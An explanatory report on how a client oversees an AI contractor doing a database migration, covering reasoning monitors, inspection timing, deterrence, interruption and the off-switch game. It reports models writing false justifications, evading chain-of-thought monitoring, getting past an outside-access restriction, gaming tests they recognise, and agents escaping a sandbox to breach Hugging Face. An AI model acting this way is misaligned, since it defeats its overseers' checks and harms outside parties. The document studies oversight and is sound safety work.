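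*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. It warned that the monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might stop working if developers change how they build models. OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025, when its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* stated that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures success by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of violations and clears 80 percent of harmless runs scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless runs.

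An agent's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, recounts a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for their choices.

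Written reasoning can still be useful when it leaves out a hint the model was given. Exame also reports 2026 work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

The reasoning also contains admissions that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in openly available models. When a model acknowledged in its reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced it, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed this 55.4 percent of the time. In 11.8 percent of the cases where a hint had influenced a model, the model acknowledged the influence in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

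Seeing more of an agent's work does not always help a monitor find violations, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of simulated work by another, GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19 percent of the records with violations when it read only the actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The monitor may have dismissed violations because the reasoning explained them plausibly, and the institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. Exame mentions other tests in which the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone had not revealed. A cautious client could run one monitor on the actions alone and a second on the actions and reasoning, then look into any run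 that either flags, but this would produce more false alarms.

OpenAI's reports became less reassuring during 2026. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' lack of control over their written reasoning as a safeguard. In September, *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports results from OpenAI's tests on more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

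OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They therefore show what Astra can do when instructed, and are weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary work. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. For a client, the decline in monitorability mainly makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If the contractor writes that it is about to do something it shouldn't, the client has as much reason to step in as before.

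The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, and training on model-generated text can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were alarmed by Astra's looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers of computation repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read the reasoning steps. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2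 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

Training might reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tested three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without that damage, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses. These results come from the method's own developers, and it is not yet known whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

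### Sequences of actions

A contractor's actions are firmer evidence than its reasoning, but a client that judges each action separately can miss their combined effect. During the migration, the contractor may export a customer table to a file, move the file to a shared folder, and give a conversion program access to the folder. Each step is normal for such a job, but if the program belongs to an outside website, the three steps together send the customers' details out of the company.

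OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Many controls for AI assistants apply to individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and referring sensitive ones to the user. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a restriction on outside access to do so. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

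OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It gives no percentages, and it tested the safeguards on the kind of failure they were built to catch. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

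Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by October OpenAI had several layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. OpenAI tried this system on recorded activity from an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That speed is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what it was looking for.

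Whenever customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI monitors for signs of misalignment, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Examining a sequence of steps takes more compute than examining single steps because the monitor has to reconsider earlier steps. If the client in the migration reread the whole log after each of the 40 batches, it would read 820 batches' worth of log, compared with 40 if it read each batch once. A running summary would avoid most of this rereading, but it might drop a detail that matters later.

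A vendor's monitor of this kind is designed to detect when a model oversteps its limits. It is unlikely to check whether the retailer's postcodes should begin with a zero, so the client still has to read some records in the database.

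## How often should the client look, and does being watched change the work?

The client also has to decide when to read the records. Its check at three o'clock on Monday found the postcode fault after 6,000 records, and a check at noon would have found it after 3,000. But every check takes time or computing, and a contractor that can predict the checks may work less carefully between them.

### Clock, phase and event

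A client can check at fixed intervals, for example by opening the new database every two hours. It can check at set stages of the work, reading one sample when the contractor finishes a table and another before the website switches over. Or it can wait for a specific event, such as spending going over 150 dollars or a run of errors appearing in the database server's log.

Checking at regular intervals limits how long a fault can go unnoticed, and the client can do it without the contractor's help. Some checks will waste money, though. If the contractor stops at seven in the evening to wait for an answer, a check at nine finds nothing new. The client can avoid this by checking after a set amount of work instead. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires certain aircraft inspections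 every 400 to 600 flight hours. In the migration, the client could check after every 2,000 records.

Checking at the end of each phase is useful before steps that would make a fault hard or impossible to fix, such as the contractor deleting the old records. But phases vary in length. If one table holds most of the customers, copying it could take thirty hours, and a client that waited for the phase to end would miss the ten-hour limit for a manageable repair.

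Checks triggered by events take little of the client's time, because the client looks only when it has a reason to. But they find only the faults that someone thought to set a trigger for. The postcode fault would have set off neither of the triggers above, since every copy command succeeded and the spending was on plan. And if the contractor runs the trigger, the client is relying on the contractor's report. A client that uses event checks therefore still needs some checks at set intervals of time or work, and has to decide how long those intervals should be.

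### A contractor that makes mistakes

How often the client should check depends on whether the contractor only makes mistakes or also cuts corners when it expects to get away with it. The honest contractor is the simpler case. Suppose the retailer's website has moved to the new database, and the retailer keeps the contractor on to update customers' details. Each check costs the client 4 dollars. The contractor makes a serious error about once every 50 hours, and each error costs the retailer 100 dollars an hour in misdirected parcels until the client finds it.

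Write c for the cost of a check, r for the number of errors per hour, d for the damage an undetected error does per hour, and T for the hours between checks. Checking costs c/T per hour. The contractor makes rT errors between one check and the next. An error is equally likely at any moment, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2, and does damage of dT/2. The expected damage per interval is rT × dT/2, and dividing by T gives rdT/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is therefore

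c/T + rdT/2.

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(rd)).

With c = 4, r = 0.02 and d = 100, this comes to two hours. The table shows the cost of other intervals in dollars per hour.

| Hours between checks | Checks | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8.00 | 0.50 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
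| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 8.50 |

A client that checks twice or half as often as it should loses only a quarter more than the minimum. This margin is useful because clients rarely know the error rate, r, well. The best checking interval also depends on the square root of r, so a client that overestimates r by a factor of four will check only twice as often as it should, such as every two hours instead of every four.

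The formula assumes that errors are rare, that their damage grows steadily, that the next check finds every error, and that the client corrects each one at once. The first assumption is safe here because, with checks every two hours, the contractor makes an error in about one interval in 25, so two errors seldom fall in the same interval. Even if a second error in the same interval did no further damage, the formula would overstate the loss by only about 1 percent.

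The assumption that checks find every error is weaker. If each check has an even chance of finding an error, some errors will get past one or more checks, so the average error lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The cheapest interval falls from two hours to about 70 minutes, and the total cost rises from 4 dollars an hour to nearly 7. The client might do better to pay for a more thorough check.

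The formula assumes that damage grows steadily, but in the migration it doesn't. An hour of copying with a wrong column wastes $4, the cost of copying those 1,000 records again. With d = 4 and the other figures unchanged, the formula gives an interval of ten hours, which is the last point at which the contractor can still make the repair. Yet the formula counts the eleventh hour as costing the same as the tenth. Where a deadline or a budget makes damage rise sharply after a certain point, the client should check well before then, whatever the formula gives.

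### A contractor that cuts corners

Suppose the contractor has agreed to compare every batch of 1,000 records with the original, field by field. Skipping the comparison saves it 10 cents of computing per batch. If the client inspects the batch and finds that the contractor skipped it, the contractor forfeits the 10 cents and pays a 90-cent penalty.

Let g be the gain from cutting the corner, P the penalty and p the chance that the client inspects. The contractor keeps g with probability 1 − p and pays P with probability p, so it expects to gain

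(1 − p)g − pP.

This is zero or less when p is at least g/(g + P). With g = 10 and P = 90, the client has to inspect at least one batch in ten, or four of the 40. At exactly one in ten, the contractor neither gains nor loses by cheating, so a careful client would inspect slightly more.

How often the client must inspect depends only on the ratio between gain and penalty. With a penalty of 9.90 dollars, inspecting one batch in a hundred would be enough. With no penalty beyond giving back the 10 cents, the client would have to inspect every batch. The client can't keep raising the penalty in order to inspect less, because a contractor can't pay more than it has, and if inspections sometimes condemn good work, honest contractors will refuse the job or charge more for it. The penalty also has to influence whatever chooses the contractor's actions. A fine falls on the company that runs the agent,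 and the agent may give it no weight unless the company has built or instructed it to.

An inspection that misses half the violations has to happen twice as often, on one batch in five. Some inspections are too weak to deter at any frequency. The contractor has to face at least a 10 percent chance of being found out, but a sample of fifty records has only about a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one record in a thousand. Even if the client took such a sample from every batch, the contractor would still profit from leaving such faults in place.

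The client seldom knows g, or how the contractor regards risk. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2011), in *Social control in a normative framework*, propose adjusting the penalty instead of calculating it. They study software agents that make business contracts with one another and can choose to break them. Their system changes the sanctions according to how the whole population behaves, and is designed to avoid more control than necessary so that agents keep making contracts. Populations that dislike risk, or care about others, end up with lighter sanctions. The system needs many contracts to learn from, so it suits a marketplace rather than a retailer with one migration.

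Deterrence also requires the client to keep inspecting when it expects to find nothing. If the threat of inspection works, each inspection finds honest work and looks like a waste of money. But if the client then stops inspecting, the contractor has a reason to start skipping the comparison. A client that is a program can commit in advance to inspecting randomly chosen batches, with no option to skip any of them.

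### Random or scheduled checks

The one-in-ten calculation holds only if the contractor can't tell which batches the client will inspect. If the contractor knows the client will inspect batches 10, 20, 30 and 40, it can do the comparison on those four and skip the other 36. It saves $3.60 and never pays a penalty. If the client picks four batches at random, skipping the comparison on any batch gains the contractor nothing on average.

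Random checks find honest mistakes more slowly than regular ones. With a check exactly every two hours, the average error lasts one hour. If the checks come at random with an average gap of two hours, the average error lasts two hours, because the expected wait for the next check is two hours no matter when the error occurs. In the example of the misdirected parcels, this doubles the expected damage and raises the total cost from 4 dollars an hour to 6. The best random schedule has an average gap of about 85 minutes and costs 5.66 dollars an hour, 41 percent more than the best regular schedule.

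Varas and colleagues analyse this conflict in a model of a regulator and a firm. The firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random. Effort makes high quality more likely but never certain. The firm earns profits in proportion to its reputation, which is the public's belief about its current quality. The regulator commits to an inspection policy at the start. Each inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the firm's quality to everyone. Varas and colleagues look for the policy that keeps the firm working at full effort while giving the regulator the best balance of information and cost.

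A fixed inspection schedule works best when the regulator mainly wants information, but random inspection at a constant rate works best when it mainly wants to motivate the firm. At a constant rate, an inspection is equally likely at any time, however recent the last one was. A firm that knows the date can make an effort just before it and relax afterwards, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". Restaurant hygiene inspections are usually random for this reason.

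When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a fixed period, because a second inspection so soon would reveal little new about its quality. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest into a pool from which it picks at random. The policy becomes an ordinary schedule if the regulator inspects every firm when the period ends, and purely random if the period is zero.

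Reputation is the firm's only reason to make an effort in this model, so the model suits contractors that depend on marketplace ratings better than a contractor that will never deal with the client again. Varas and colleagues leave out fines, but expect that direct monetary incentives would favour scheduled inspection because they weaken the temptation to slack. This fits the simpler calculation above, where a large penalty reduces the number of random inspections the client needs and lets it time most of its checks to find errors.

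Other models support schedules for different reasons. Varas and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear, who found in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. Suppose inspections in the migration are so costly that the client can inspect only two of the 40 batches. If it picks them at random from all 40, each batch has a 5 percent chance of inspection, which is below the 10 percent needed to deter the contractor from skipping the comparison. If the client announces that it will pick both from the 20 batches that contain customers with open orders, the chance for those batches rises to 10 percent, and the contractor does the comparison on that half of the job.

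The best timing for inspections also depends on what the agent's effort achieves. Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, considers a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The agent can work or shirk, and the principal fires it if an inspection finds it shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly brings the breakthrough sooner, and random ones are best if work mainly delays the breakdown. By this reasoning, a client should schedule its checks on a contractor that is searching for the cause of a bug, and randomise them on one that is keeping a database from failing. The migration involves both kinds of work, since the contractor is trying to finish the copy without losing anything.

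Inspecting on a fixed schedule is also more attractive when the contractor admits its own faults. In the model in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), where the agent can disclose that it has fallen out of compliance, the principal gets the most compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while the agent is reporting a problem. In the migration, the contractor could tell the client at noon that it had found a fault and expected the repair to take three hours, and the client would postpone the next inspection until after the repair.

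These results are theoretical, and each model covers only one or two considerations. For the migration, they suggest that the client should schedule checks within the first ten hours and before any deletion, when finding an error is most valuable. The client would also check a few batches chosen at random, to give the contractor a reason to do the comparisons on the rest.

### Watching to correct and watching to influence

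Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish preventing mistakes from preventing the damage they cause, and checking can serve either purpose. Monitoring for correction depends on what the client finds, and the contractor need not know about it. Surveillance is meant to influence the contractor, so it works only if the contractor knows that someone may look. A single inspection can do both. When the client reads fifty records on Monday, it finds the postcode fault, and the contractor may take more care over the next batch if it learns of the inspection.

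Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that surveillance can raise or lower the contractor's trustworthiness, meaning how able and willing it is to do the task well. A watched contractor may concentrate harder or become nervous. It may also conclude that the client doesn't trust it, and do only what the client can check. The deterrence calculation leaves out these harms because it assumes that surveillance never makes the work worse.

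If surveillance lowers trustworthiness, a client that checks more will find more faults, and may take them as proof that the checks were necessary. To learn whether the checks caused the faults, it would have to compare similar work done with and without surveillance. Economists have run such experiments on people.

### The hidden costs of control

The best-known experiment is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). In each pair of participants, one plays the principal and the other the agent. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives twice that number. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Each agent states how much they would give in either case. A purely selfish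 agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when the principal left the choice free | Average given when the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. A minimum of 5 or 10 points left the principal worse off on average, while a minimum of 20 was high enough to offset the loss. These averages combine two opposite effects, because a minimum forces selfish agents to give more but leads generous agents to give less. When Kosfeld and Falk asked the agents how they felt about control, most of those who had reacted badly described it as a sign of distrust.

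The finding has only partly replicated. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found that they were usually too small to undermine control significantly. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

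Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants the questionnaire from the original study, which asked how motivated they would be in various imagined jobs, and these answers did resemble the original ones. To explain why people reacted to control more strongly on paper than in the game, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem less willing to act on their resentment of control when doing so costs them or someone else money. Surveys of how workers feel about monitoring may therefore overstate its effect on their work.

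Outside the laboratory, Landry, Lange and colleagues used data from nearly 3,000 households to look for hidden costs of explicit incentives, such as conditional rewards and punishments. They found little evidence of such costs (*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*).

None of this directly tests inspection. The principal in Kosfeld and Falk's game removes some of the agent's options rather than watching it, which is closer to writing a stricter contract. The results give a client reason to be careful about setting a minimum that generous contractors would have exceeded anyway. For example, a contractor that would have compared 500 records per batch may compare only 50 if the client requires at least 50. The results are weaker evidence that a person would do worse work because the client reads a sample of it.

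### Artificial contractors

Falcone and Castelfranchi wrote in 2002 that they expected artificial agents to be too simple for such effects. This was reasonable for the programs of the time, since a script that copies records works the same way whether or not anyone reads the log. A language model, however, takes its instructions as text, so a sentence about surveillance can change its output.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested this by running 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each debate, four copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, argued for ten rounds. Their instructions included one of five notices about who was watching, and each notice was used in 20 debates. Two notices said that observers were monitoring and evaluating the agents, and one of these identified the observers as university researchers. A third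 said that an automated auditing system was monitoring the agents and that no humans were present. The other two said that nobody was monitoring the debate, either because the agents were completely isolated or because the researchers were only an audience.

The researchers measured the variety of the agents' vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Between the first round and the last, this ratio rose by 24.9 percent with monitoring by people, 24.2 percent with monitoring by unnamed observers, 22.2 percent with the automated auditor, and 17.7 percent with the passive audience. The differences between the five versions were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.031). The effect on message length was much stronger. Agents with a passive audience wrote the longest messages, averaging 1,239 characters.

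Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that the model adapts to being observed, and adapts more to human observers than to automated ones. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The gap between the automated auditor and the other observers is about two percentage points, and they describe this version inconsistently, in one place as monitoring by a machine and elsewhere as a reworded statement that nobody is watching. Message length may also account for some of the difference in vocabulary. Longer texts repeat more words, which tends to lower the ratio, and the agents with the longest messages also showed the small rise of 17.7 percent.

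Even so, the experiment contradicts the expectation that artificial agents would not react at all. The model wrote differently when the only change was a notice about who was watching. But the debates had no right answer and offered no shortcuts, so the experiment can't settle whether the model would also work harder or more honestly when watched, or whether a contractor would skip comparisons when it believed no one was watching.

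In the debates, the notice told the model whether anyone was watching. A model might also infer from the details of a task that the task is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it would weaken a common kind of inspection, in which the client mixes test jobs with known answers into the real work. Suppose one job in ten is a test, and the contractor recognises 80 percent of the tests and never mistakes a real job for one. It works properly on the tests it recognises and cuts corners on everything else. Of every 100 jobs, 92 look real to it, and only two of those are tests. Its chance of being caught on any job where it cuts corners is therefore about 2 percent, well below the 10 percent that deterrence requires. To reach 10 percent, the client would have to make about 36 of every 100 jobs a test.

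The client can avoid this by inspecting real work and choosing what to inspect only after the contractor has delivered it. If the client picks four of the 40 batches at random on Wednesday, the contractor can't have known on Monday which four they would be. The contractor may still guess from the contract, or from its past dealings, that this client never inspects. Choosing after delivery is also too late to prevent anything the contractor can't undo, so the check before deletion has to stay on the schedule.

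### The effort of the reviewer

The calculations so far assume that each check takes a fixed amount of resources and has a fixed quality. When a person does the checking, the quality depends on how much effort they think it deserves. *Who Should Do What?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, models this. A coordinator gives each task to the AI, to a human, or to the AI with a human reviewing its work. The human prefers to spend less effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. The paper analyzes stable arrangements, in which neither side would gain by changing what it does, and how they shift as AI improves. In its numerical experiments, adapting the allocation in this way improved overall performance within limits on accuracy and cost. These experiments are simulations, so they don't show how real reviewers behave.

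This adjustment can outweigh the benefit of a better contractor. Suppose a retailer's contractor gets 10 percent of addresses wrong and a careful reviewer catches nine errors in ten, which leaves 1 percent wrong. The retailer then switches to a contractor that gets only 2 percent wrong. The reviewer finds so few errors that she begins to skim, and she catches only four in ten. Now 1.2 percent of the addresses are wrong, slightly more than before, although the new contractor makes a fifth as many errors. Skimming may be a sensible use of her time if she also bears the losses from wrong addresses, but if the retailer bears them, she is saving effort at the retailer's expense. The retailer could add a few known errors to her pile and count how many she finds, but it would then be checking the reviewer as well as the contractor.

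Skimming affects deterrence too. If inspections catch only 40 percent of skipped comparisons, the client has to inspect one batch in four instead of one in ten.

When a contractor has a good record, the client can reasonably check less often for mistakes. If the error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, the best interval between checks doubles. But the rate of inspection needed to deter cheating, g/(g + P), doesn't depend on the contractor's record, and the record may be good only because the contractor expects inspections. As results improve, the client can space out its scheduled checks, but it should keep random inspections at the rate that deters cheating.

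## How can the client correct the work while it is under way?

Falcone and Castelfranchi sort interventions into five kinds by their effect on the delegated task. The client can stop the task. It can take over some or all of the work, which they call substitution. It can change the task so that the contractor pursues a different result. It can keep the intended result but specify the work more or less tightly. Or it can leave the contractor's activity as it is and add actions that repair the result. The client can do each of these by sending a message or acting directly on the work.

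| Intervention | By message | By acting on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the task | "Stop copying." | The client withdraws the contractor's password for the new database. |
| Taking over part of it | "Leave the payments table to me." | The client copies the payments table itself. |
| Changing it | "Move only customers who have ordered this year." | The client removes the other customers from the list that the contractor is working through. |
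| Specifying it more tightly | "Store postcodes as text." | The client sets the postcode column to accept only text. |
| Repairing the result | "When you finish, put the missing zeros back." | The client runs a script that puts the zeros back. |

The client's Monday message combined two of these. "Store postcodes as text" specified the work more precisely, and "recopy the records already moved" was a repair. It helps to consider them separately because there may be a cheaper repair. Recopying 6,000 records cost 24 dollars, but if every postcode has five digits, a short script could restore the zeros for a few cents. The client would still have to specify the format, or the contractor would keep making the same mistake.

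The client can also correct the work by loosening the specification. If the client has asked the contractor to work through the tables in alphabetical order and another program has locked the second one, the contractor will sit idle until the client drops the requirement.

### Messages and direct action

A message works only if the contractor reads, understands and follows it. Direct action needs none of this, so it suits a contractor that has crashed or stopped listening, but it can also disrupt harmless work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, which supplies the closed environments that agents work in. The shutdown stopped harmless work too, and OpenAI later restored the service with heavy restrictions.

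Direct action also leaves the contractor with outdated information about the work. If the client puts the zeros back without telling the contractor, the contractor's next check may find 6,000 postcodes that differ from what it wrote, and it may remove the zeros again. A client that acts directly should therefore usually send the contractor a message as well.

A supervisor can also change what the contractor sees. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) describes SupervisorAgent, a program that watches a group of language-model agents and steps in when an exchange looks risky. Its mildest intervention is to approve behaviour that looks repetitive but is productive. A stronger one adds a short hint to the information an agent has just received. The strongest corrects that information, if necessary after a second agent has checked the facts. In the migration, the supervisor might correct a column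 list that wrongly gives postcodes as numbers. The contractor would then choose the right format without an instruction, but if the supervisor were mistaken, the contractor would have no evidence left that the correction was wrong.

### From trigger to response

Before choosing among these interventions, the client has to notice that something has changed and work out why. Tomašev and colleagues describe a cycle in which a trigger leads to a diagnosis, a response is chosen and carried out, and monitoring resumes.

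The triggers for a correction can be external or internal. External triggers occur when the client changes or cancels the task, a resource becomes unavailable or more expensive, a more urgent task needs the same resources, or a security system flags a possibly harmful action by the contractor. Internal triggers concern the contractor's performance. The contractor may fall below the agreed speed or quality, exceed its budget or need a larger one, produce something that fails a check, or stop responding.

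Say that the contractor has copied 10,000 records by seven on Monday evening, and then slows to 250 an hour. The remaining 30,000 would take another 120 hours, until Saturday evening. That delay is a trigger, but the client needs to find its cause before deciding how to respond. If the contractor's program is at fault, a different contractor might finish in time. If the old database is slow because the retailer is running a backup, any replacement would be just as slow, and the client should wait or move the backup.

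Diagnosis includes deciding how quickly to respond. The client can compare several responses if it has time, but in an emergency it needs one it prepared in advance. For instance, the contract could name a backup contractor that takes over automatically if the first misses a checkpoint. Responses range from adjusting a setting, such as the batch size, to handing part of the work to someone else or dividing up the whole task again. The client can also pass the problem to whoever delegated the task to it, or to a person.

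Tomašev and colleagues base the choice mainly on reversibility. If a failed piece of work can be reversed, a program may hand it to another contractor without asking anyone. If the work is critical and irreversible, a failure should lead to immediate termination or a human decision. Termination needs care, since a contractor that has already deleted half the old records should not simply stop there.

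Automatic responses can also trigger one another. If two contractors are both barely good enough and the client switches whenever the current one falls behind, the task may pass back and forth, and each time the newcomer has to relearn the structure of the databases. Tomašev and colleagues propose three remedies. A cooldown period stops contractors from bidding again too soon. Damping makes a contractor's reputation change slowly, so that one bad night doesn't reverse the ranking. Fees that rise with each transfer make frequent switching expensive. All three also delay switches that the client ought to make, so a client that finds its contractor uploading customer details should be exempt from the cooldown. A client with only two contractors to choose from could use a simpler rule and switch only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of switching.

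### What makes an interruption safe

An interruption is safe if whoever takes over can either continue the work or undo it. This depends on how the contractor prepares before anyone interrupts it.

The work needs stopping points at which the data are consistent. Databases provide these through transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the contractor copies records in batches of 1,000, each as one transaction, and has to stop at record 28,417, the database discards the unfinished batch and keeps exactly 28,000 records. The contractor loses at most an hour's work and four dollars, or six minutes and 40 cents with batches of 100.

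A transaction covers only what happens inside the database, so the contractor also needs a record of its side effects elsewhere. It should enter each action in this record before acting and mark the entry as done afterwards. If it crashes in between, the client can see from the unmarked entry which action to check. With a complete record, the client can decide what to do about each side effect.

| What the contractor has done | What can reverse it |
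|---|---|
| Copied 28,000 records | Deleting them from the new database |
| Deleted the same 28,000 records from the old database | Restoring them from a backup or from the new database, except for any details lost in copying |
| Emailed 300 customers about the move | Nothing, but a second email can correct the first |
| Spent 112 dollars on computing | Nothing |

The second email is a compensating action, which makes up for some of the harm but doesn't restore the earlier state. It is usually safest to undo the steps in reverse order. Without a backup, the contractor has to restore the old records from the new ones before deleting the new ones, because deleting them first would destroy the only copy.

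The client's instruction to stop has to reach every running process. For example, the contractor agent may have started four copying programs and a scheduler that restarts any that fail. Stopping only the agent leaves all five running. If the agent stops the copying programs first, the scheduler restarts them, so the agent should stop the scheduler first, then the copying programs, and confirm that each has stopped.

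A client that can't rely on confirmations can revoke the contractor's access. Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing this automatically when a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, by invalidating access tokens for the contractor and everyone it has hired. But a contractor without access can't clean up, so the client could replace the token with one that permits only the clean-up, or do the clean-up itself.

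### Approval before an action or a halt during it

Some actions could do too much harm for the client to rely on interrupting them halfway. For these, the client can set an approval gate, a point where the contractor must describe its next action and wait for permission. Tomašev and colleagues recommend standing permission for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, they recommend giving the contractor access only when it needs it and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

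A gate adds a review and a delay every time, whether or not anything is wrong. Relying on a halt avoids both when the action is sound, but a bad action does some damage before the client notices it. If the reviewer catches every wrong action, the gate is worthwhile when a is less than qH, where a is the cost of an approval, q is the chance that the action is wrong, and H is the damage a wrong action would do before a halt took effect.

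Suppose each approval costs 5 dollars in delay and each step has a 2 percent chance of being a mistake. If copying a bad batch wastes 4 dollars, requiring approval would save 8 cents on average, less than the delay costs, so the client should rely on halting the work instead. Deleting the old customer table by mistake might cost 10,000 dollars and take less than a second, too fast for the client to halt it. Requiring approval for the deletion saves 200 dollars on average, or 80 dollars if the reviewer catches only four mistakes in ten.

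An approval covers only what the reviewer understood. A request to "remove duplicates" could mean deleting 12 records or 3,000, so it should identify the records, and the approval should lapse if those records change before the contractor acts. If a client requires approval at every step, its reviewers may start approving requests without reading them.

### The off-switch game

A contractor that can bypass an approval gate needs a reason to wait for the client. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice as a game between a human and a robot, here the client and the contractor. The contractor wants whatever is best for the client but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the client to allow it or switch the contractor off. Or it can switch itself off, which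 is worth zero.

For example, a contractor has found records that look like duplicates and could merge them. It believes there is an 80 percent chance that merging would be worth 50 dollars to the client, and a 20 percent chance that it would cost the client 100 dollars because the records belong to different people with the same name. Merging at once is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 dollars on average. If the contractor first proposes the merge to a client that knows which case applies, the client allows it only when it helps, so proposing is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 dollars on average. The contractor therefore gains an average of 20 dollars by accepting correction.

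In general, let U be the value of the action to the client and π(U) the probability that the client allows it. The contractor's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

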